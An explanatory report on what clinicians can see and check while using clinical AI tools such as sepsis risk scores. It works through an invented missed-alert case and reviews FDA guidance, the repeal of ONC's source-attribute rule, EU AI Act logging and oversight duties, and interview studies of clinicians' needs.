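# Runtime monitoring of clinical AI: what clinicians can observe while using a tool

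## The steps behind an AI output and who can see them

Clinical decision support is software that gives clinicians information about a particular patient when they have a decision to make. ONC's *Clinical Decision Support*, a page from the US federal office for health information technology, lists order sets, documentation templates, guidelines, diagnostic aids and computer alerts as examples. Many of these contain no artificial intelligence. A programmer writes a rule, such as a warning when a doctor orders a drug to which the patient is allergic, and anyone with access can read the rule and see why the warning appeared. An AI tool replaces the written rule with a model, a mathematical function whose settings (its weights) are fitted to a large number of past cases. An inference is one run of a trained model on one patient's data to produce an output.

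A model that did well in testing can still give a wrong output for a particular patient, perhaps because a laboratory result is late or the patient is unlike anyone in the training data. Runtime monitoring means checking a model's inputs, behaviour or output while it is in use, early enough to affect that patient's care. How much of this a clinician can do depends on which steps behind an output are at least partly visible on the screen.

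### Four kinds of tool

*From Algorithm to Bedside* (Abdelqader, Alkhateeb and colleagues, 2026) sorts clinical AI by function. Most of the clinical AI that a clinician encounters during a patient's visit falls into four kinds of product. Risk scores use entries in the electronic health record to produce a numerical estimate of the chance of an event, such as sepsis or a transfer to intensive care. Image triage software analyses scans as they arrive and moves suspicious ones up the radiologist's worklist. Language-model assistants answer questions or summarise a chart in prose. Ambient scribes draft the visit note from the conversation between doctor and patient.

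The four kinds of tool differ in how easily a clinician can check their output by hand. A radiologist can look at the flagged scan. A doctor who was in the room can compare the draft note with memory, though an omission is easy to miss. Checking a language model's answer takes longer because someone has to trace each statement back to the chart or a reference. As Abdelqader and colleagues warn, a fluent paragraph can still be wrong. Risk scores are the hardest to check. *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5* (Churpek, Carey and colleagues, 2025) describes a deterioration score that combines 97 inputs through a large set of decision trees, a calculation nobody can redo at the bedside.

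The boundaries are not firm. *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* (2025) describes a sepsis score that uses a language model to take in clinical notes along with the usual laboratory values. The score went live in two San Diego emergency departments in May 2024.

### One sepsis alert, step by step

Sepsis is life-threatening organ dysfunction caused by the body's response to an infection, and early treatment improves survival. The patient below and his numbers are invented, but the steps follow real products, chiefly COMPOSER, a sepsis model that the University of California San Diego developed and runs in its emergency departments. The description of COMPOSER comes from *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024).

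A 71-year-old man arrives at 13:10 with fever and confusion. A nurse records his vital signs, and a doctor orders blood tests, including lactate, a substance that tends to rise when sepsis is severe. At 14:00 software pulls his data from the health record, but the lactate field is empty because the sample is still in the laboratory. COMPOSER pulls data every hour. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the second version of the sepsis model from Epic, a large US vendor of health records, produces a score every 15 minutes.

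Input fields are often empty. In the intensive care data behind *Improving sepsis prediction in intensive care with SepsisAI* (2024), 79% of the hourly input points were missing. Some gaps are expected in hourly data because staff repeat most laboratory tests daily. Going live can add more gaps. *Deployment and validation of the CLL treatment infection model* (2024) reports that a Danish team met "unexpectedly high levels of missingness" in key inputs when it connected a leukaemia model to the record. *Real time machine learning prediction of next generation sequencing test results* (2025) reports that live inputs were distributed differently from the stored data even after careful matching of the fields.

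The software must now do something about the missing lactate, and products differ a good deal here:

- COMPOSER keeps the last known value and, where there is none, inserts an average, as Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know*, explain.
- SepsisAI carries laboratory values forward for 24 hours and vital signs for 4, which cut the missing share from 79% to 22%.
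- eCARTv5 carries lactate forward for 24 hours and then treats it as missing.
- Epic's second version leaves most gaps unfilled, because its type of model can handle blanks, but it replaces a blank oxygen field with "room air". A patient whose oxygen supply nobody has charted therefore enters the calculation as someone breathing without help.

In the invented case the software inserts an average of 1.8 mmol/L, an unremarkable value. The true figure, when it comes, will be 4.2.

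Leaving the field blank might not have been safer. Churpek and colleagues note that clinicians tend to order lactate only for patients who are actively deteriorating, so a missing result is itself informative. In the data behind *Early Detection of Septic Shock Onset Using Interpretable Machine Learners* (2021), a lactate result was available for 6,037 of 6,486 patients who developed septic shock (93%) but only 25,352 of 43,332 who did not (59%). A model fitted to records like these may treat a blank as a sign of slightly lower risk. That is reasonable if the doctor saw no need for the test, but not if the doctor ordered it and the laboratory is running behind.

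The model returns a score of 38 on a scale of 0 to 100. With the true lactate, it would have returned 58. The hospital's alert threshold is 45, so no alert appears. Anyone who opens the man's chart sees "38" in the same typeface as every other patient's score. Shashikumar and colleagues warn that when a lot of data is missing, a patient without overt signs of sepsis can get a low score, which can create a "false sense of confidence".

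A score of 38 usually does not mean a 38% chance of sepsis. Dutta and colleagues state that a score of 60 on the Epic model did not equate to a 60% risk, and of the cut-offs they examined, a score of 9 best balanced missed cases against false alarms. On eCARTv5, also scaled from 0 to 100, the moderate-risk cut-off is 93, and only 9.0% of the scores at or above it preceded a death or a transfer to intensive care within 24 hours. A clinician who moves between two hospitals that use different models could reasonably misread both scores.

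Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Suppose a tool gives each of 100 patients a 20% risk of sepsis. If about 20 of them develop it, the tool is well calibrated at that level. If only 8 do, the stated risk is two and a half times the actual rate. The tool may still rank patients correctly. If 16 of another 100 patients rated at 40% develop sepsis, the higher score marks the group at greater risk, although both probabilities are far too high. A doctor who starts treatment at a 15% risk would treat the whole 20% group, even though its actual rate is 8%. Nobody can detect the problem from a single output, because a single patient either develops sepsis or does not.

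At 15:20 the laboratory posts the lactate of 4.2. The 16:00 run returns a score of 61, and an alert appears when the nurse next opens the chart, two hours after the run that should have triggered it. Dutta and colleagues cite a 4% increase in mortality associated with each hour's delay in treatment. In San Diego the alert shows the top reasons for the model's score, and the nurse can choose "no infection suspected", "sepsis treatment/workup in progress" or "will notify MD immediately", or close the chart without answering. The first response silences the alert for 8 hours, and either of the other two responses silences it for 12.

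The earlier absence of an alert was harder to interpret than the alert itself, because clinicians at the bedside cannot tell why the San Diego alert is off. The score may be below the threshold, but the alert also stays off when nobody has the chart open, when an earlier response has silenced it, or when staff have already started the standard sepsis treatment.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence shows it to be wrong. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (2026) separates errors of commission, where a clinician follows bad advice, from errors of omission, where a clinician fails to act because no prompt came. A nurse who relaxed at 14:00 because of the 38 would have made an error of omission. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists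 rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The product was simulated and wrong in 12 of the last 40 cases, so these figures do not apply directly to a working clinic.

Alert fatigue has the opposite effect, making people less responsive to warnings when there are many and most need no action. The design of sepsis tools makes this fatigue likely. The San Diego team set its threshold to catch 80% of sepsis cases, a level at which about one alert in five had been correct in earlier testing. At the Epic cut-off of 9, staff would have to evaluate 8.7 hospital visits to find one true case.

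No one can know until later whether the invented alert was right. Boussina and colleagues count a case as sepsis only if the patient received at least four days of intravenous antibiotics, so an alert on a Monday cannot be confirmed before Friday. The time between an output and when anyone can know whether it was correct is called the label delay. In *Validation is not enough*, a study of four deployed tools in one healthcare organisation, Kopanitsa (2026) gives a label delay of 3 to 14 days for a sepsis tool and 2 to 8 weeks for a diagnostic tool in outpatient clinics. Whether an alert was right also depends on the definition of sepsis. Among the same 198,494 hospital visits, Dutta and colleagues counted 5,832 sepsis cases under the definition common in research and 2,366 under the one US hospitals use for quality reporting.

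### Who can see each step

The table shows a typical case for a risk score that a hospital has bought from a vendor. The informatics team is the hospital staff who connect such tools to the health record and maintain them. Products and contracts differ, so any cell may be wrong for a given tool.

| Step | Bedside clinician | Hospital informatics team | Vendor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data pulled from the record | The chart, but not which entries the software copied or when | Connection settings and errors; the copied values if the hospital stores them | The list of inputs; live values only if the vendor hosts the tool |
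| Missing values filled | Nothing | The general rule, if the documentation gives it; seldom the value inserted for one patient | The rule and the code |
| Model run | Nothing | Whether the run finished, and the score | The weights; intermediate results if the vendor hosts the tool |
| Threshold applied | Whether an alert appeared; seldom the cut-off | The cut-off, which the hospital often sets | The recommended cut-off |
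| Alert displayed | The score and alert text, sometimes the main reasons | A record of alerts fired | Little, unless the hospital shares it |
| Clinician's action | Own action and the reasons for it | The button pressed and later orders | Little, unless the hospital shares it |
| Outcome | This patient's course, while in the clinician's care | Outcomes for all patients, after days or weeks | Summaries, if the hospital shares them |

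San Diego built COMPOSER itself, so the last two columns largely merge there. The Mass General Brigham hospitals, where Dutta and colleagues tested the Epic model, are in between. Epic fixed the model's structure and list of inputs, while the hospitals matched those inputs to their own records and trained the model on about 250,000 of their patient visits. The buyer of a black-box tool, at the far end, sees the inputs and outputs but not the weights or intermediate results. When Shashikumar and colleagues compared COMPOSER with the Epic model then in use at one of their hospitals, they had the Epic scores but no access to the model itself.

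At 14:00, the nurse needed one line of text saying that the lactate was pending and that the score was based on an average. Access to the weights would not have helped her, because that information arises before the model runs. *Metrological and Algorithmic Traceability of Machine Learning in Laboratory Medicine* (2026) makes the general point that preprocessing code, data interfaces and thresholds can all alter the output a user sees, so the trained model is only one of the things to check. A vendor could keep its weights secret and still display which inputs were missing.

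### Facts about the tool, signals about one output, statistics over many

Discussions of transparency in clinical AI often run together three sorts of information, and the missing lactate separates them fairly well.

Facts about the tool in general, such as its purpose, training data and tested accuracy, do not change from patient to patient (US rules call them source attributes). They might show the nurse that the score uses lactate, but they cannot show her that this patient's lactate was missing at 14:00.

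A hospital team or the vendor usually does performance monitoring, which measures a deployed tool's accuracy over many past outputs to catch drift, a change over time in patients, data or practice that can make a model less accurate. The San Diego team keeps a dashboard that compares the median of every input with limits drawn from the training data, and recalculates accuracy every two weeks. A new laboratory workflow that delayed every lactate result by two hours might well show up on such a dashboard, but one late sample would not move the median.

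Signals about this output concern only the inference on the screen. Examples include a note that lactate was missing and COMPOSER's "indeterminate" label, which the software applies when a patient's data resemble neither the septic nor the non-septic examples that the developers stored for comparison. Only these signals count as runtime monitoring in the strict sense. Because of label delay, meaning that the correct label becomes available only later, they can give clinicians a reason to doubt an output but cannot establish whether it is correct.

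Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, make a similar distinction between real-time oversight, where a person can halt or override a single output before harm occurs, and systemic oversight, where people watch aggregate behaviour in order to retrain or redesign the system. For a tool that flags bleeding on head CT scans, a radiologist who corrects one patient's report is doing real-time oversight, and a safety officer who tracks drift is doing systemic oversight. Both can use the same raw data. Kopanitsa points out that missing inputs and late data are observable at the moment of inference, but his study adds them up by month. A hospital team can see from a monthly average of missing lactates that something has changed, but the nurse might have telephoned the laboratory if the tool had shown the missing lactate beside the 38.

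### What each kind of evidence can show

There is no standard method for evaluating these tools before or after deployment, a gap that *Toward a responsible future* (2024), produced by a working group with more than 200 participants, identifies as a central difficulty. The evidence therefore comes from different kinds of sources. Rules and product documents show what vendors must disclose or say they will disclose, but not whether anyone reads it. Interviews and surveys record what clinicians notice and want, which may differ from what would help them.

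Records from deployed tools show what happened in real care but give little evidence of why. Boussina and colleagues found lower sepsis mortality after their alert went live, but both emergency departments had the alert throughout that period, so there was no comparison group from the same months. Retrospective tests run a model or a warning method on stored cases with known outcomes. They can measure how often a warning would have been right, but they leave out the live data problems that the Danish team met. *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* (2025) describes a silent trial as running the model on live data without delivering its predictions to users. Such a trial can reveal live data problems, but not how people respond to the predictions. Experiments with clinicians measure that response and, with random assignment, can identify its cause, but they often use simulated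 cases and more frequent errors than occur in practice. Engineering designs show that someone could build a given check, but they are not evidence that the check works until a hospital runs it.

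## What rules require tools to show clinicians and to record

The law sets the minimum that a nurse or doctor can count on finding in any product of a certain type, though some vendors show more. For the invented sepsis patient, the question is whether any rule required the software to mark his missing lactate at 14:00 or to record that it had used an average instead. US law treats medical devices and health record software separately, and the European Union has its own AI law.

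### The US device exemption

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States, and software that helps to diagnose or treat disease can count as one. In 2016 Congress exempted some of this software. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the agency's guidance on where the exemption stops, and the current version, dated 29 January 2026, replaced one that was about three weeks old. Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a consultancy's transcript of the document, gives the four criteria in the statute. Software is exempt only if it meets all of them:

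1. It is not meant to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test instrument, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as an electrocardiograph.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, either about a patient or of a general kind such as a clinical guideline.
3. It supports a health professional, or makes recommendations to one, about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
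4. It is meant to let that professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so as not to rely primarily on the software when deciding about an individual patient.

Under the first criterion, software that analyses a scan is a device, and this includes image triage tools. A lactate result in the chart is medical information under the second criterion, whereas FDA treats a continuous stream of readings, such as those from a glucose monitor, as a signal. According to FDA, software fails the third criterion if it issues one specific directive. However, the agency does not intend to enforce device rules where only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria.

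Only the fourth criterion bears directly on what the clinician sees. FDA recommends that vendors meet it by providing four sorts of information:

| What FDA recommends | Where the vendor may put it | Kind of information |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose, intended user and intended patients | Software or labelling | Fact about the tool |
| Required inputs, how to obtain them and how good they must be | Software or labelling | Fact about the tool |
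| How the developers built and validated the algorithm, and on what data | Software or labelling | Fact about the tool |
| Relevant patient-specific information and other "knowns/unknowns" | Software output | Signal about one output |

The middle column matters because labelling includes documents that come with a product, so a vendor could put everything in the first three rows into a manual that nurses on a night shift will not open. FDA places the fourth item in the output itself, and its examples of unknowns are "missing, corrupted, or unexpected input data values", which is very nearly the warning the nurse needed at 14:00. FDA also advises vendors to avoid information overload by putting the facts most relevant to the decision first and making further detail available. A short warning about the lactate would do this.

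The nurse's tool probably falls outside this part of the guidance. FDA does not consider software for "a critical, time-sensitive task or decision" to meet the fourth criterion, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis of the recommendation. The agency bases this position on automation bias, which it expects to increase when a situation requires urgent action.

In its examples, FDA would not enforce device rules against software that predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but the same software is a device if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours. FDA also would not enforce the rules against a tool that estimates mortality 90 days and one year after a lung transplant for use in planning. A tool that predicts death in hospital from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate escalation of care, is a device.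 A sepsis alert that prompts treatment within hours looks much more like the tools FDA considers devices.

So the recommendation to display missing inputs is advice on how to qualify for an exemption, and tools for the most urgent decisions cannot qualify. FDA regulates those tools as devices and can examine their safety and effectiveness before they go on sale. A reviewer might well ask about missing data, but the guidance does not address which requirements apply to software that is a device. A clinician therefore cannot infer from it that a regulated sepsis alert will show which of its inputs were missing.

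There is a reasonable case for treating urgent tools this way. If clinicians have no time to check a recommendation, an explanation on the screen is a poor safeguard, and a regulator should test the tool beforehand instead. The case is weaker for leaving out a warning about a single missing value. Clinicians can read "lactate pending" in a second or two, and it prompts them to call the laboratory without having to review the algorithm. Testing before sale and warnings during use address different failures, so a rule could require both.

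The boundary between device and non-device software is also unclear. The 2022 guidance dealt with time-critical decisions under the third criterion. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that FDA moved the limit to the fourth criterion without changing its overall approach, and still did not explain when a decision counts as time-critical. Given the cardiovascular example, a score that predicts deterioration 24 hours ahead seems to be a device. Vendors have to guess whether a score that predicts it a week ahead is one too.

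The guidance is also not binding. FDA states that "should" means recommended, not required, and that vendors may take other approaches as long as the professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation. The statute is binding, but it doesn't list what software must display. Since exempt software does not need FDA clearance, its maker is usually the only party that has judged whether the display is adequate. None of the four recommended items is a stored record, so a vendor could follow all of them, flag the missing lactate at 14:00, and keep no record of having shown it.

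### Source attributes in US health records

Many risk scores reach clinicians inside the electronic health record, where a different federal office, ONC, has set the rules. ONC certifies health record software, and although certification is voluntary, its conditions affect nearly every hospital in the country. Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), another law firm's summary, reports that more than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians use certified products.

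In January 2024 ONC published the HTI-1 rule, which added such a condition for predictive tools. The rule took effect in stages, with the new decision support criterion replacing the old one on 1 January 2025, according to ONC's *HTI Timeline Fact Sheet* (2023). From then on, certified software that supplied a predictive tool had to make 31 source attributes available to users. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a blog article on the rule's later repeal, these covered the developer and funding source, the tool's purpose and intended patients, known risks, training data, validation and performance results, and plans for maintenance and monitoring. People in the field often call the set a model card or compare it to a food nutrition label.

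Every one of these is a fact about the tool, so even a perfect card could not have flagged the missing lactate.

The card also did not have to appear next to the score. According to the *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) from HIMSS, a health technology association, a vendor could provide the plain-language descriptions by direct display, by "drill down" or by a link out of the software. The regulation, as reproduced in ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2025), required access for "a limited set of identified users". ONC's *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024), however, said that all clinical users can have access, and urged clinicians to ask their leadership and software developers to "show me the source attributes!" A clinician who has to ask does not have the card on screen, and some nurses may never have had permission to open it.

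The software had to indicate when certain information in the card was "not available for review", for example when the developer had supplied nothing for an attribute. The requirement did not cover blanks in a patient's data, so it was less like runtime monitoring than it sounds.

The duty covered tools that a certified developer supplied as part of its product. On an explanatory page, also called *Decision support interventions*, ONC included tools that another company had built if the certified developer explicitly offered customers the means to use them. A model that a hospital built and connected itself, as San Diego did with COMPOSER, is a different case because no outside developer supplies it.

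### The repeal of the source attributes

ONC proposed removing the source attributes in December 2025, less than a year after they had become available. The final rule, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), known as HTI-5, appeared in the Federal Register on 28 October 2026. Landi (2026), in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*, describes ONC as having significantly scaled back its approach. The proposal would have removed 34 of 60 certification criteria. Vaidya (2026), in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*, counts 14 removed and seven revised. The final rule still removed the source attributes, along with a related requirement that developers manage the risks of their predictive tools.

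The repeal takes effect on 28 December 2026. GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, a report to Congress on the rule, gives that date for everything except three amendments that start on 1 January 2027, and Nonalgorithmic gives it for the source attributes specifically. Until then, the HTI-1 requirement remains in the regulations, and a hospital can still ask its vendor for the card. After a lapse in government funding, ASTP/ONC's *Certification Criteria Compliance Dates Enforcement Discretion Notice* (2025) temporarily relaxed enforcement, giving developers until the end of February 2026 to finish updates for this and other criteria that were due on 1 January. From 28 December, vendors may still publish cards, but federal certification will no longer require them to.

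ONC set out its reasons in the December 2025 proposal. Two executive orders pointed towards deregulating AI, one by revoking the earlier order on safe AI and the other by calling for a review of actions taken under it. ONC then gave four arguments of its own:

- Most clinicians lack the time or technical background to use the information during care, and there was no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had accessed, recorded or modified a source attribute.
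- The expected benefits had not appeared. ONC had once estimated savings of up to $3 billion over ten years from better choices of sepsis models alone.
- The rule burdened certified developers while leaving alone other technology companies that sell similar tools.
- Developers had told ONC that the requirements held back innovation.

The claim about lack of time came from an interested party. ONC's footnote cites a letter from the EHR Association, whose members make health record software and bore the cost of writing the cards. The EHR Association (2026) later welcomed several of the final rule's changes, though its statement does not mention source attributes. The association is probably right on the narrow point, however. Nonalgorithmic, which opposes the repeal, agrees that few clinicians read the card at the bedside.

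The third argument doesn't fully support ONC's conclusion, because uneven coverage is as good a reason to extend a rule as to repeal it. ONC in effect anticipated this objection by acknowledging that it lacks the legal authority to treat similar technologies alike.

### Whether anyone read them

ONC's strongest claim, the one about a single doctor, nurse or administrator, concerns published evidence. How much we can infer from it about actual use depends on whether that use would have left a public trace.

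Suppose it is initially equally likely that hospital staff used the attributes regularly and that nobody used them. If regular use had a 20% chance of producing public evidence within the first year, finding none raises the probability of non-use from 50% to about 56%. If that chance was 90%, finding none raises the probability of non-use to about 91%. Both chances are invented for illustration, but the true one was probably closer to 20%, because vendors and hospitals hold the data on who opens which screen and have little reason to publish it. A committee that read a card and decided not to buy the tool would be even less likely to write a paper about it.

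To show that clinicians do use another certified feature, the reconciliation of a patient's medication lists, ONC cited in the same proposal testing reports that large vendors had filed for 2024. Epic's customers alone had reconciled 66 million medications. Usage figures can therefore become public when vendors report them. But the first software with source attributes went into use at the beginning of 2025, so reports on 2024 could not have counted anyone opening the attributes, and ONC was looking for evidence in the first months when any could exist.

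Most commenters on the proposal opposed the repeal. Nonalgorithmic reports that some of them said the card's intended readers were a hospital's governance, procurement and safety teams, not bedside clinicians. They seem right about the purpose of the information. Training data and validation results bear on whether to buy a tool and where to switch it on, and a committee makes those decisions perhaps once a year. A count of openings during patient care would miss almost all of that use, even though five people reading a card carefully before a purchase could affect tens of thousands of patients.

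It does not fully answer ONC, though, because ONC's sentence also included administrators. The commenters, at least according to Nonalgorithmic, argued about who the readers were but did not count them either.

The California attorney general's office opened an inquiry in August 2022 into how hospitals deal with racial and ethnic disparities when they use commercial decision tools. Many hospitals told the office that they relied on the vendor's assurance that a tool was ethical and unbiased, and that they generally lacked insight into how vendors had built their models, according to a letter from the attorney general (California Department of Justice, 2026). The letter also cites a March 2025 survey by the Coalition for Health AI, an association of health systems and technology companies, in which about 90% of more than 150 respondents rated AI transparency as important. The coalition has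 since introduced its own version of a model card in 36 health systems, including Kaiser Permanente.

Much of this is evidence of demand. Hospitals' complaints about vendors' secrecy show a need that source attributes might meet, but not that anyone opened one. The survey asked about transparency in general, and its respondents were members of an organisation that promotes transparency, some of them from technology companies and universities. The 36 health systems are better evidence of use, since an institution that adopts a model card has at least arranged to use it. However, those are the coalition's cards, not the screens that HTI-1 required.

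The attorney general also argued that if providers find the cards hard to use, the government should revise them. Low use would not rule out a need for better cards since, as he noted, cards with inadequate or misleading content would be of little use to anyone. He added that Texas had recently settled with a healthcare AI developer over false claims about its products.

On balance, ONC reasonably doubted that source attributes helped clinicians during a visit, but it had weak grounds for concluding that hospitals did not use them. Before deciding, it could have asked the main vendors how often people in each job role opened them. Its more defensible argument is that a costly requirement should have some demonstrable benefit. Vaidya reports expected savings of $1.5 billion from HTI-5, but that figure covers the whole rule and says little about the cost of the cards themselves. Under a year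 is also a short time to find such benefits, since a hospital may take longer than that to choose a sepsis model, install it and measure the results.

The repeal changes nothing for the nurse at 14:00, but it is a loss for the people who chose the tool. Nonalgorithmic observes that the card gave a hospital's AI committee something to demand before a tool went live and a record of the vendor's promises to compare with later performance.

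### Logging and oversight in the European Union

Neither HTI-1 nor FDA's guidance on exempt software requires anyone to store an inference log. The closest general requirement in the United States comes from the federal security rule for patient data, which requires hospitals to record activity in systems that hold electronic health information. Such an audit trail can show that a nurse opened a chart at 14:05, but it need not show what a model calculated or which inputs it used.

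The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, goes further. Its main duties concern "high-risk" systems. AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, is high-risk if the device rules require an independent body to assess it before sale. Those rules require this assessment for most software that informs diagnosis or treatment, so commercial sepsis scores and image triage tools will generally be high-risk. The Act also lists some uses that are high-risk in their own right, including the triage of emergency patients. It divides the duties between the provider, normally the vendor, and the deployer, normally the hospital.

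Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must capture events relevant to identifying risks, to the provider's monitoring after sale and to the deployer's monitoring during use. The article lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a public place, so medical tools have no such list. Logs for biometric identification must include the time of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result.

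No such list specifies what the maker of a sepsis model must store. A log entry saying that the model ran at 14:00 and returned 38 might satisfy Article 12 without mentioning that the lactate value was an average used in place of a missing result. A hospital could argue that replacing a missing value is itself an event relevant to risk and belongs in the log. The text allows that reading but doesn't require it, so technical standards will probably have to settle the question.

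Article 19 requires the provider to keep the automatically generated logs under its control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Article 26 places the same duty on the deployer for logs under the deployer's control. Six months is ample time to find out whether a sepsis alert was right, but it may be too short for a cancer missed on a scan, which can take years to come to light. Each duty covers only the logs that party controls, so when a black-box tool runs on the vendor's servers, the hospital may hold little more than the score, while the vendor holds the inputs as the model received them. Neither article gives bedside clinicians a right to see the logs.

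Article 13 covers the information about a tool that its deployer, here the hospital, must receive. Most of this information resembles the American source attributes. The instructions for use must describe the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks and required input data. They must also explain, where relevant, how the hospital can collect, store and interpret the logs.

Article 14, on human oversight, comes closest to requiring a signal about a single output. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to understand the system's limits, detect anomalies and unexpected performance, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and disregard or override it. Article 26 requires the hospital to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence,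 training and authority.

It is debatable whether Article 14 would have required the nurse's screen to show "lactate pending". A person could hardly interpret a score of 38 correctly without knowing that the software had substituted the average for one of its main inputs. But the software was designed to do this, so a vendor could argue that there was no anomaly to detect and that the instructions for use already explained the practice. The article states what the overseer must be able to do and lets the provider decide how. That is sensible in a law covering everything from recruitment software to surgical robots, but it means clinicians have no specific item to look for.

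None of these duties applies yet. Amendments in 2026 delayed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed high-risk uses, including emergency triage, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The rules for devices may change again, because the European Commission proposed in December 2025 to move devices to a part of the Act where most of these articles would not apply directly. For now, European clinicians depend on the existing device regulations, which require instructions for use and monitoring after sale.

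### Voluntary guidance and purchase contracts

In the United States, accreditation and purchasing may restore some of what HTI-5 removes. The Joint Commission, the country's largest accreditor of hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI published joint guidance on the responsible use of AI in September 2025. It recommends that healthcare organisations set up governance for AI tools, assess them for risk and bias, monitor their quality after deployment, train staff, and report safety events voluntarily and confidentially. Hospitals do not have to follow the guidance to keep their accreditation.

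The guidance is for institutions and relies mainly on information from vendors and performance monitoring over many cases. A hospital could follow it closely and still show a nurse an unmarked score of 38. A safety report creates a record of an individual case, but only after someone notices that something went wrong, and a low score that raised no alert is easy to overlook.

A purchase contract can be more specific. Nonalgorithmic recommends that hospitals write the 31 attributes into their agreements and require them again with every model update. A buyer with enough bargaining power could also ask for missing inputs to be displayed in the output itself, which FDA recommends for exempt software, and extend that request to urgent tools. Small hospitals may find this difficult, and the result will vary between contracts.

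Nonalgorithmic also urges hospitals to keep their own record of overridden alerts, reversed outputs and the time each review took. Its example comes from insurance, where a Medicare pilot uses AI to screen requests for treatment. In Texas, the software approved 62% of requests, and the figure rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed the rest, which means they reversed more than half of the cases the software had not approved. Outsiders learned this because the government had kept records and released them as a result of a public records lawsuit.

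## What clinicians say they see and need

No rule clearly required the nurse's screen to mark the missing lactate, so a clinician sees such a note only if a vendor or hospital decides that people want it. *Understanding Clinicians’ Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Mingels, 2026) reports interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts, held in the Netherlands in 2024, on what clinicians should know about an AI tool. The clinicians all worked in academic hospitals or a specialised institute and had come across AI tools at work. The experts had developed such tools or helped introduce them.

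Near the end of each interview, the participant looked at three descriptions of the same model. The first was a Model Card, a technical summary that Google devised for developers. The second was Model Facts, a short format for clinicians based on the boxes that explain a drug's benefits and risks to patients. The third was TRIPOD-AI, a checklist for academic papers on prediction models. Participants liked the first page of Model Facts best and the Model Card least, and thought none of the three was enough by itself.

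Most of the clinicians wanted to know which patients the developers had used to train the model. One asked whether a model trained only on N1 cancers would suit a patient with N2 disease, where the cancer has spread further into the lymph nodes. The clinicians were less satisfied with the area under the curve (AUC), a single figure for how well a model ranks patients by risk, because they could not tell from it whether an output was good enough to base a treatment on. Several preferred the rates of missed cases and false alarms at the threshold they would use.

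AI experts and clinicians differed over warnings. Some AI experts wanted the software to block predictions for patients outside its intended population, or at least to show a pop-up. Clinicians were divided. Some expected colleagues to tire of pop-ups and ignore them. One pointed out that a fit 72-year-old may function better than their age suggests, so the clinician should judge whether the model applies. This last point is a good argument against blocking the prediction, but a weaker one against a short note beside the score, which leaves the decision with the clinician.

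Mingels and Penders (November 2026) reanalysed the same 16 interviews and interpreted them somewhat differently. In their account, clinicians cared less about technical transparency than about how to act on an output within their existing routines, while AI experts gave more weight to technical characteristics and performance figures. Clinicians also reported little legal or organisational support for dealing with an uncertain or mistaken output.

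The reanalysis uses the same transcripts, so it is not a replication. The difference in emphasis may come partly from the interviews, because people who have just been given three model descriptions will talk about what a model description should contain. Only 8 of the 26 clinicians invited took part (31%), and some of the 16 participants already knew Mingels. Interviews on this scale can identify questions that clinicians have, but can't show how many clinicians would ask them.

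### Questions about the score on the screen

Clinicians looking at a patient's score ask different questions from clinicians looking at a description of a model. In another set of 15 interviews, researchers showed prototype displays of an early warning score for hospital inpatients to physicians and nurses with at least five years' critical care experience. The scores came from eCART, the model family that includes eCARTv5. The researchers revised the displays after the first seven interviews.

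Several participants asked about the age and origin of the data. One wanted laboratory results more than 24 hours old greyed out. Another asked whether the model simply used the last charted level of consciousness. A third doubted that the score would reflect a patient's blood pressure 15 or 30 minutes after a dose of intravenous fluid. The researchers took some questions, such as how the model could know what a clinician had done, as signs that participants did not understand prediction models. They may have been right, but that question is also sensible, because the software runs once an hour on the data staff have charted.

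Participants also wanted to see trends, because they would attend to a patient with a rising score before one with a higher score that was falling. An intensive care clinician might want to see three days of scores, and an emergency doctor a much shorter period. Participants wanted the patient's other data nearby as well. A heart rate of 84 looks normal by itself, but one participant would worry about it in a patient whose haemoglobin had fallen from 9 to 6 since the day before, because the heart should be beating faster after that much blood loss.

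Participants were less interested in how the model calculated the score, at least during a busy shift. One said that if the patient's age made up most of the score, nothing could be done about it. Participants had asked to see the age and spread of readings, but the "comet" graph the researchers designed to show this was unpopular.

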